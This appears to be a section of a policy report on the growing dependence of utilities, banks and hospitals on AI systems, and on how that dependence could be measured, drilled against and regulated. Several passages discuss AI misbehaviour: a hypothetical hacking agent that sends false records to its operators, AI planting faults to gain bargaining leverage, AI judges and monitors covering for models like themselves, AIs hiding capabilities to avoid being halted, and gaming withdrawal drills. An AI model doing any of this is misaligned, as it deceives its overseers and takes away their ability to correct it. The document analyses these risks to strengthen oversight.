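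In programming, the clearest finding is that people learn less when AI does the work. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI help with unfamiliar coding tasks reduced scores on a later skill test by 17%. People who handed the tasks over completely learned least, as *Agents That Teach* (2026) also stresses. They didn't have the skill at the start, so the experiment shows a failure to acquire it rather than a loss of existing skill.

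How people use AI seems to matter as much as how often they use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Their later performance was more closely related to how much reasoning they had done themselves than to how often they had asked for help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests. Users whose records showed stronger signs that AI was replacing practice improved more slowly, except among those who had reached elite competitions. Strong programmers may use AI differently, or those who used it badly may never have qualified for those competitions.

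None of this establishes that skills are declining across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this is hard to settle because experiments can measure what a few people learn, while companies' usage data cover millions of people but record only the work they finish. A utility's own records would have the same limitation, because an engineer who is learning and one who is not can turn in identical work.

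Dependence would take longest to reverse where people were never trained to do the work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, warns that organizations that stop hiring junior developers now will have no senior ones in five to ten years. That is too strong if some firms keep hiring or if AI helps people learn faster. Still, a doctor who is out of practice may recover within months, while a company needs at least about ten years to produce an engineer with ten years' experience, however much it is willing to pay.

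Some work done with AI may also have no earlier method to return to. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do, in which 36.9% described work previously beyond their reach. As in the hospital example, losing the AI would end that work even if nobody had lost any skill.

### Why AI makes it easier to change suppliers

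The best argument against lasting lock-in is that AI can do the work of moving to a replacement system. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, described one such move in "Rewriting Bun in Rust". One engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude had moved about 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. A rewrite of that size would once have taken a team a year or more, and many companies would never have attempted it. If a utility could have its control software rebuilt in two weeks, the software's complexity would give the original supplier very little leverage.

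Bun was a favorable case because the engineer could check the new version's behavior against the old one's, and a mistake in a test run harmed nobody. Grid software, by contrast, runs physical equipment, and regulators may take months to approve a new version however quickly an AI writes it. Approval can be a bigger obstacle than the technical work, as with the Pentagon's replacement of Claude and the locked Polish trains.

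To read 535,000 lines in 11 days, an engineer would have to read more than one line a second for ten hours a day, so whoever supervises a move like that has to rely on tests and the AI's own account of its work. A company that leaves its old supplier this way may end up with a program that its staff understand less well than the old one. Anthropic owns Bun and also made the AI that did the move.

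Changing the AI model is often easier still. The teams in Lyu and colleagues' study usually began with the cheapest model that might work, and built the surrounding software so that it could serve several models. One builder said an updated model could overtake their current choice within days and force them to switch again. Teams that keep the same model still have to retest their agents when the supplier updates it, because the update can change how an agent behaves even if the team has changed nothing.

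This is a reason to doubt a November 2026 warning from the Republican chairmen of two committees in the US House of Representatives that Chinese AI models would take years to remove if American companies let them become established (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairmen compared these models, which anyone can download, with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Removing it later took years, and Congress had to pay billions of dollars.

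Workers have to climb towers to replace network equipment, but the software that uses an AI model can usually send the same request to a different model. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) gives the examples of Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Companies like these could probably switch models much faster than the carriers could replace their equipment. As with the Pentagon's copy of Claude, the developer's leverage comes mainly from future versions.

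The chairmen's warning is stronger on two other points. They found that much of the use is hard to track, and nobody can remove a model without knowing where it is. They also found that the United States had no competitive open alternative at the price and performance companies wanted, so a ban would cost users money even if the technical work were easy. The report describes free distribution of these models as a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence. If that is right, a government is engineering dependence through cheap and useful products, much as Hirschman described in the 1940s.

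### Leaving one AI and leaving AI

Suppose a power grid is worth 100 a year to its utility with its present AI. A rival AI would make it worth 95, but moving to it would cost 50. Without any AI, the grid would be worth 20, because the old skills have gone. If the present supplier withdrew, the utility would move to the rival and end up with 45 in the first year, a loss of 55. Now suppose AI tools cut the cost of moving from 50 to 5. The loss would fall to 10, and the supplier would have little bargaining leverage left.

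The loss from having no AI at all is 80 in both cases. Making it cheaper to switch suppliers does not reduce that loss and could increase it over time, because a utility that can always find another AI has less reason to keep paying for engineers as a last fallback.

That matters only if a utility could lose every AI at once. A government might order a pause after a serious accident, or researchers might find a dangerous flaw that all the leading models share. A supplier of computing power might fail, which would affect many AI companies if a few cloud providers served nearly all of them, as in British finance. AI systems that bargained together, or an agreement among their owners, would have much the same effect. These events are less likely than trouble with one supplier, but competition would not protect against them.

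In *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) discuss this broader kind of dependence. They write that AI is becoming essential to running the American power grid, transport and communications. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still have. They expect people to have fewer opportunities to step in or go back as AI replaces human workers. AI also runs on this infrastructure, so during a long blackout the AI needed to restore power might have no power itself.

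Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive. This implies that it is not too expensive yet, and the evidence from banks and hospitals mostly supports that.

AI could also help people keep or rebuild their fallbacks by writing manuals, explaining old code and training new engineers. The Microsoft developers in Choudhuri's survey had begun writing down knowledge they used to keep in their heads, because their AI needed it, and a human successor could read the same notes. But a utility has to get this help while it still has the AI, or it will be left with only the 20 in the example.

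### Users who did not want a model to go

Attachment can make removal harder even when a good replacement exists. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. In February 2026 the company removed it from ChatGPT again, after about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

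The protests kept the model available for about six more months. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to listen to subscribers who might cancel, but those reasons weakened as most people moved to newer models. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the remaining 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people, but their objections did not stop the second removal. The model did not ask for anything, and OpenAI made every decision.

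The episode is therefore reassuring evidence that an owner can withdraw a popular model if it wants to and has something else to offer. It is much less informative about withdrawing a model that a hospital needs. The hospital would have fewer users than ChatGPT, but it could point to patients who would die without the model, and it might not have an alternative within two weeks.

### Stopping an AI that is still running

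Cutting an AI's electricity is one way to stop it if its owner cannot or will not switch it off. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly within the law.

They describe cutting the power as the last of six steps, because it is the least precise and most costly. Before that, people would try to detect the problem, revoke the AI's passwords and network access, have the developer shut down the model, have the operator shut down the data center, and force network companies to disconnect it. Each step can fail. For example, the AI might hold passwords nobody knows about, or copies might be running on machines the developer does not control.

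In Colgan and colleagues' main example, a medium-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data center space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts collecting payments disguised as consulting fees. Nobody at the company notices because the agent sends it false records. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted version. The scenario is invented, but Colgan and colleagues report signs from testing that agents may be able to avoid monitoring, and say that agents have already obtained and used passwords unknown to their operators.

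Cutting the power might not work even if officials knew what to cut. They would have to find the right building, and because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, they would have many more and smaller sites to search. Data centers also have backup power, which in two recent events kept them running after they lost their connection to the grid. If the operator refused to cooperate, the government would probably need a court order, which takes time.

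Colgan and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the danger is serious but people still expect the government to follow the law, which would probably include an AI putting pressure on a utility. They leave out the most extreme emergencies, in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles. They also leave out AI systems that could move to other computers faster than anyone could issue an order, because cutting the power would be useless against them.

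The delay affects bargaining as well as safety. In the first grid example, people's share rose from 60 to 80 because they could impose a loss of 40 on the AI. If an order to cut the power takes weeks, and generators keep the servers running in the meantime, that loss may be close to 0, and people's share would fall back to about 60.

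## How slowly growing leverage could be detected

A utility that wants to know how much leverage an AI has gained over it has to measure how much it depends on the AI and find out whether anyone planted the faults it suffers. It can measure and reduce its dependence without knowing whether the faults were planted, but it needs to know that to decide whether to keep the supplier, warn other customers or call the police.

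In a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) give another reason to look at dependence by itself. They warn of a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have enough access and authority to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, and malfunctions might happen even if developers solved alignment.

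### What to measure

The time people need to restore a function without the AI is probably the most informative indicator, because it largely determines what they lose if bargaining fails. A power utility can measure it by switching the AI off and timing its staff until they restore a minimum level of service, such as power for hospitals and water pumps. It then has to compare that time with how long people can hold out. If the hospitals have diesel for three days, an increase in recovery time from one hour to four does little harm, but a recovery time that stays at four days is already dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about the gap between what AI can do and what people can control, which may widen and still leave an adequate margin, or may already be unsafe without widening.

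A large organization cannot time every function every year, so it also needs to know what share of its functions have a tested fallback. It lists the functions whose loss would do serious harm and counts those where staff have run the fallback successfully in the past twelve months. Managers should report the number as well as the percentage, because a percentage can mislead when the total changes. In the Bank of England's survey of financial firms, the share of AI systems that firms rated highly important fell from 16% in 2024 to about 7% in 2026, but Wraight reports that their number grew.

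Counting suppliers is difficult because several companies may sell products built on the same AI model. If three vendors use one model and its developer withdraws it, all three products fail together, so the vendors count as one supplier for this purpose. The utility can find this out only if its contracts require vendors to name the model they use and report any change.

Job titles in personnel records are a poor guide to how many people can still do the work without AI. The utility could instead test a random sample of engineers each year by having them run the grid through a difficult evening in a simulator, without AI. People who normally approve the AI's recommendations should take the same test.

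To estimate the share of exclusive repairs, those that only the original AI could make in time, the utility could send a random tenth of its non-urgent faults to an outside team and set the deadline that a real emergency would impose. A repair log is not enough, because if the original AI does every repair, the log has no evidence of whether anyone else could have done it in time. The estimate would be rough if the sample were small. For example, if outsiders missed the deadline on 12 of 30 faults, the best estimate would be 40%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%.

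These five indicators concern what people would lose. Mohseni recommends also tracking how much of what AI systems need, such as labor, chips and power, still requires people. No single utility can do this, but a government could ask data centers, chip factories and power companies how much of their output would continue for a month, and for a year, without human workers. Counting jobs would not be enough, because a data center that cut its technicians from fifty to five would need people as much as before if it still had to shut down without those five.

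### Three years of good service

The table follows an imaginary utility for three years after an AI redesigns its control software. The figures are invented.

| | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes without power per customer, past year | 90 | 70 | 62 | 58 |
| Hours to restore control without the AI | 6 | 20 | 65 | 200 |
| Vital functions with a tested fallback, out of 20 | 18 | 13 | 8 | 3 |
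| Suppliers with different underlying models | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Engineers able to run the grid unaided | 14 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Repairs that only the original AI can make in time | 10% | 25% | 45% | 80% |

Over these three years, four engineers leave each year, and the utility doesn't replace them. Managers postpone tests of the fallbacks, first because of storms and then because of a budget review. One rival vendor adopts the same model that the utility already uses, and another stops selling control software. The only change customers notice is that they have fewer power outages.

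Suppose each hour without control of the grid costs the utility 2 million dollars. Losing the AI would have cost it 12 million dollars at the start, for 6 hours without control, and would cost 400 million after three years, for 200 hours. If no other supplier could help sooner, these amounts are also the most the utility should be willing to pay at each point to get the AI back. The limit on what the AI could successfully demand has therefore risen more than thirtyfold, even though the service improved every year.

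Restoration time passes the hospitals' three-day limit about a month into the third year. If a new engineer needs two years of training, the utility would have had to start training replacements about a month after installing the software, when it could still restore control in six or seven hours. If it waited until restoration time looked alarming, it would start too late. The staff figures give an earlier warning, because the utility can list from the first day which of its 14 engineers are due to retire. Persuading some of them to stay would probably also be cheaper than training replacements.

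### Withdrawal drills

Most of these figures come from withdrawal drills, planned exercises in which people switch an AI system off to see how well the work gets done without it. A utility might first practice in a copy of its control room that runs on recorded data. It could then run one district by hand on a mild spring night, and later the whole region for a full shift. Staff would time each step and write down everyone they had to call for help.

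Other industries also prepare for the loss of systems they depend on. Netflix wrote a program, Chaos Monkey, that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, so its engineers have to build services that survive the loss. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilots could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble.

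A drill adds risk as well as overtime costs. Suppose manual control raises the chance of a blackout during one shift from 0.1% to 0.5%, and a blackout costs 10 million dollars. The drill then adds 40,000 dollars of expected damage. With 60,000 dollars of overtime, its total expected cost is 100,000 dollars. In a hospital the added risk would fall on patients, so a simulation may be the only acceptable drill for some functions. The manager also takes a personal risk by holding a drill, because they would have to answer for a blackout during it but would rarely have to answer for skipping it.

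A utility can pass its drills and still be unable to manage without its AI. An eight-hour exercise doesn't show how staff would cope in the third week without AI, when they are tired and maintenance has piled up. A utility that drills alone can borrow engineers from its neighbors, but the neighbors would need those engineers themselves if everyone lost the same AI at once. Staff may also use AI during a drill without realizing it, for example in a weather forecast or a vendor's telephone support. A team that can operate the grid may also be unable to repair it. To test that, the utility could put a known fault in a copy of the software and measure how long its own staff take to find it.

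The conditions also matter. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI in critical infrastructure can handle familiar kinds of uncertainty but struggles when one failure sets off others in ways its training did not cover. If so, people are most likely to have to take over when the grid is already in its worst state, rather than on a mild spring night.

An unreliable fallback can also pass its drills by luck. One that fails one time in five will still pass three drills in a row about half the time. An AI that knew about a drill in advance could improve those odds by leaving the grid in an easy state. The utility should therefore try not to tell the AI when a drill is coming, though an AI that reads staff rosters and email may find out anyway.

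### What a fallback is worth

Suppose the imaginary utility keeps a team of engineers for 3.8 million dollars a year and runs two drills for another 200,000. With the team, it can restore control in 20 hours instead of 200, so losing the AI would cost 40 million dollars instead of 400 million. The team and drills together cost 4 million a year and save 360 million each time the utility loses the AI. They pay for themselves if that loss happens more often than about once in 90 years, or with a probability above about 1.1% a year.

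The team saves less if the AI is still available at a price. If the utility and the AI's side split the gain from a repair equally, the utility pays 200 million without the team and 20 million with it. The team then saves 180 million, and its break-even probability doubles to 2.2% a year. Nobody knows the real probability for any utility, but a person would have to be quite confident in the AI and its owner to put it below 1% or 2%.

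By the same arithmetic, keeping a fallback for everything is not worthwhile. If losing an AI that summarizes meetings would cost a company 50,000 dollars, a fallback that costs 100,000 dollars a year can never be worth it. An organization therefore has to choose which functions get fallbacks, and the list of those whose loss would do serious harm is a sensible place to start.

An organization may have less reason to keep a fallback than its customers do. If customers bear nine tenths of the damage from a blackout, keeping the team saves the utility only 36 million of its own money, so the utility breaks even only if it expects to lose the AI about once every nine years. This difference between the company's interest and the region's is the usual reason for regulators to require a fallback.

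### What regulators already require of banks

Financial regulators have gone furthest in tracking dependence on suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and to distinguish those that support critical or important functions. The firm must also have an exit plan for these functions, and must test and review it. On the register's standard form, firms report how easily they could replace a supplier and whether they could bring the work back in-house. Regulators who combine the registers can see which suppliers many firms share.

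DORA has no special rules for AI, but it defines technology services broadly enough to cover a model that a bank pays to use over the internet. Its coverage of some other uses is weaker. A bank that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers may have no contract to register, and a bank that buys software that relies on another company's model may overlook its dependence on the model's developer. A bank can also meet the exit requirement by planning to move to another AI supplier, so even a well-tested plan may not show whether the bank could work without AI.

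European regulators can also oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 of them, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), officials at a Paris conference on December 2, 2026 said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future, but gave no timetable. One criterion is whether firms have suitable alternatives to the supplier, and a lack of alternatives is a large part of what dependence means in bargaining.

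The regulator in charge of a designated supplier can demand information, carry out inspections, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties. But *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury designates the suppliers, and the Bank of England and two other regulators can then set rules for them, gather information and investigate (HM Treasury, *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties*, 2024). The first four designations, of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies, took effect on July 13, 2026. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other firms on November 17 (Wraight,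 *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, and the government expects the list to stay short.

Even for those nine, the oversight covers only the resilience of particular services to financial firms. The suppliers must manage risks to those services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, but the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* stresses that each bank remains responsible for its own contingency planning. Separate British rules, which come closer to the indicators above, require banks to set a maximum tolerable length of disruption for each important service and to test whether they can stay within it.

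The European Central Bank has advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. A second provider gives much less protection if it uses the same model as the first.

Power and water companies fall outside both regimes, although an AI failure there could do more immediate harm. Pendleton and colleagues observe that when an AI model fails at a bank, a customer might get a needless fraud alert, while a failure at a utility could cut off power and water. The comparison understates the damage a failing bank can do, but it is still a good reason to extend registers and tested exit plans to utilities and to require that some of the plans work without AI.

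### Finding out whether somebody planted a fault

A repair by somebody other than the original supplier often gives the best evidence about a fault. Siemens staff and the Polish railway's hackers both found suspicious code this way. Before the original AI touches a failed system, the utility should save a full copy of the software, settings and logs, because a repair can destroy the evidence. Outside engineers can then study the copy while the AI repairs the live system, so restoring power after a blackout doesn't have to wait for the investigation.

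The outside engineers look for the cause of the failure and what triggers it. A formula that fails at unusually high loads could be an ordinary programming mistake. A failure that depends on the date, or on which company holds the repair contract, is much harder to explain as a mistake, because running a grid does not require that information.

Outside code review can find a planted fault before it does harm. Reviewers compare the software with its specification and ask what each unexplained part is for. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work, to read 500,000 lines. A utility can reduce the work by having reviewers read only the parts that could stop the whole grid, but an AI that knew which parts they read could put the fault elsewhere.

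A 2024 case shows how much a review can miss. A contributor who had spent more than two years gaining volunteers' trust planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free program used on many of the world's servers. Anyone could inspect the project's files, yet nobody reported the backdoor until Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was not looking for sabotage, investigated why logins were taking about half a second too long.

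Comparing failure rates across suppliers requires no access to the code, but it can detect planted faults only if they are common. Suppose two suppliers have each built 1,000 control systems, and about 5% of them fail in an ordinary year. Chance alone could easily make the two suppliers' failure counts differ by 15 or more. A supplier whose AI had planted faults in 50 systems would stand out once those systems failed, but a single planted fault would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

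The timing of failures can be more revealing than their number. Suppose 40 systems fail during the year after their owners hire a different company to maintain them. If the failures were spread evenly, three or four would happen in the first month. Twelve in that month would be very unlikely by chance. But new maintenance companies also make mistakes with unfamiliar systems, so investigators would need to check how many failures other suppliers' customers have in the first month after changing maintenance companies.

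Regulators already collect some of the data for such comparisons. The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). To help with attribution, incident reports would also need to record which AI model built or ran the failed system, who repaired it, and whether anyone else had tried.

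None of these methods works well against an intricate design, because it contains no hidden defect to find. Investigators could time outside engineers repairing several AI systems' versions of the same software, but if one system's designs were consistently harder to repair, investigators would still not know why. The test proposed earlier, which changes only who will get the repair work, is better suited to answering that question.

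### How often a warning sign is right

If planted faults are rare, even a good warning sign will mostly flag systems that have none. Suppose 1 system in 1,000 has a planted fault. Investigators look for code that checks the date when nothing in the specification calls for it, and they find it in 80% of systems with a planted fault and 5% of the rest. They also look for failures soon after a change of maintenance company, and they find these in 70% of systems with a planted fault and 2% of the rest. The table shows what they would find among 100,000 systems, assuming the two signs are independent within each group.

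| Systems | With a planted fault | Without one | Chance that one of these has a planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| With the first sign | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| With both signs | 56 | About 100 | 36% |

A system with only the first sign almost certainly has no planted fault, although the sign is sixteen times as common among systems that do have one. Ordinary systems are so numerous that 5% of them far outnumber 80% of those with a planted fault. The odds of a planted fault start at 1 to 999. The first sign multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16, and the second by 0.70/0.02, or 35. For a system with both signs, the odds are 560 to 999, a probability of about 36%.

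When a system has a 36% chance of containing a planted fault, investigators should look closer but not accuse anyone. If a full outside investigation costs 200,000 dollars, examining every system with the first sign would cost about 1 billion dollars. Examining only those with both signs would cost about 31 million dollars but would miss 44 of the 100 planted faults.

The jump to 36% depends heavily on the signs being independent. Very complicated software might both contain odd date checks and fail more often when new people maintain it. Suppose that among ordinary systems with the first sign, the second appears in 20% instead of 2%. About 1,000 innocent systems would then show both signs, and a system showing both would have only about a 5% chance of containing a planted fault. Investigators should therefore prefer signs that come from different kinds of evidence, and check how often the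 signs occur together in systems known to be innocent.

Nobody knows the true rate of planted faults either. If it were 1 in 100,000, a system with both signs would have only about a 0.6% chance of containing one. But a confirmed case in one system would be evidence about the AI that built it, and so about the other systems that AI built. If investigators then estimated that 1 in 10 of those systems had a planted fault, one with only the first sign would have a 64% chance of containing one. Investigating one suspicious failure thoroughly may therefore be more useful than looking quickly at many, especially if customers share what they find.

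### Reviewers and systems that conceal what they know

There is far more AI-written code than people can read, so AI will probably do much of the reviewing. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of planted faults. If two such reviewers make unrelated mistakes, only 9% of the faults will get past both. If they are copies of one model and tend to miss the same faults, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed. A reviewer built on the same model that wrote the software may also share that model's goals and choose not to report a fault it has seen. In the experiment with AI judges described earlier, several Claude models gave wrong verdicts to protect behavior they approved of in another Claude model.

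Mohseni shows how such a problem could escalate. In the earlier example, selfish AI systems spread unless punishment took at least a fifth of their resources on average. Suppose monitors detect 80% of selfish systems and take half the resources of each one they detect. The average penalty is then 40%, so the selfish systems die out. But if the monitors come from the same population, and selfish monitors report nothing, detection falls to 40% once half of all systems are selfish. The average penalty falls to 20%, which only just cancels the advantage of selfishness. Beyond that point, selfish systems take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor. Using a model from another developer only partly solves the problem, since developers often train on similar data, and it is still useful to have people review a small random sample.

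AI systems might also hide what they can do. Mohseni proves a result about this for a situation in which people would halt a highly capable AI if they recognized it. Such AIs must be fairly rare, because otherwise people might halt even an AI that seemed ordinary, and how capable an AI is must reveal nothing about its goals. Write V for the value to the AI of continuing to run and η for the probability that people detect the concealment. If hiding costs the AI less than

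(1 − η) × V,

every highly capable AI hides its capability, whether or not it is aligned with people. For example, if continuing is worth 10 to the AI and people detect 30% of attempts, it will hide as long as that costs less than 7. If hiding costs only 1, people would have to detect at least 90% of attempts to discourage it.

In this model an aligned AI also hides its abilities, because it too values continuing to operate, perhaps to go on helping people. Concealing its abilities would therefore not prove that an AI had bad intentions. The result applies only to AIs that value continuing to operate and understand what the evaluation is for. That is a strong assumption about present systems, though Mohseni cites research in which language models deliberately did badly on ability tests when researchers made them do so.

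Hidden capabilities would distort measurements of how much AI needs people. If an AI could run a data center without technicians but concealed this, a survey would overstate its need for technicians. People would then think they had more leverage than they did, and might discover the mistake only when they tried to use that leverage.

People have similar reasons to conceal things. If a failed withdrawal drill automatically meant removing the AI, a manager who liked the AI would have reason to schedule the drill for an easy night or understate the restoration time. Mohseni advises against basing a decision to halt AI on capability alone, because that rewards concealment. For the same reason, a regulator could respond to a failed drill by requiring more engineers, and remove the AI only if a supplier or manager falsified the results.

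### Who would act on a slow trend

Good measurements help only if someone has both the authority and a reason to act on them. In the imaginary utility, the personnel department knows about the retirements, the purchasing department about the suppliers, and the control room about the skipped drills. None of them is required to combine this information, and the board has little reason to act because it sees that outages are falling.

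Laws about dangerous AI tend to take effect when an incident occurs. A California law, for example, requires the leading developers to identify and report "critical safety incidents". A utility that loses four engineers a year never has an incident to report. Research can also leave out gradual changes. Stix and colleagues sort ways of losing control of AI by how severe and how lasting the harm would be, but they exclude gradual disempowerment from their report because it is so uncertain.

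Financial firms expect their dependence on critical suppliers to become a bigger problem. In the Bank of England's survey, 40% of respondents rated it a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years, as Wraight reports. A committee of British members of parliament has accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), rejected this description and said the Bank was already acting. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed in advance what level of dependence should prompt which action.

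Regulators could set such levels while the figures are still good. For instance, they could require the imaginary utility, as a condition of its license, to hire and train engineers once restoring control without the AI takes more than 24 hours. The utility would have had to start about two months into the second year, when it still had nine or ten people who could teach the others.
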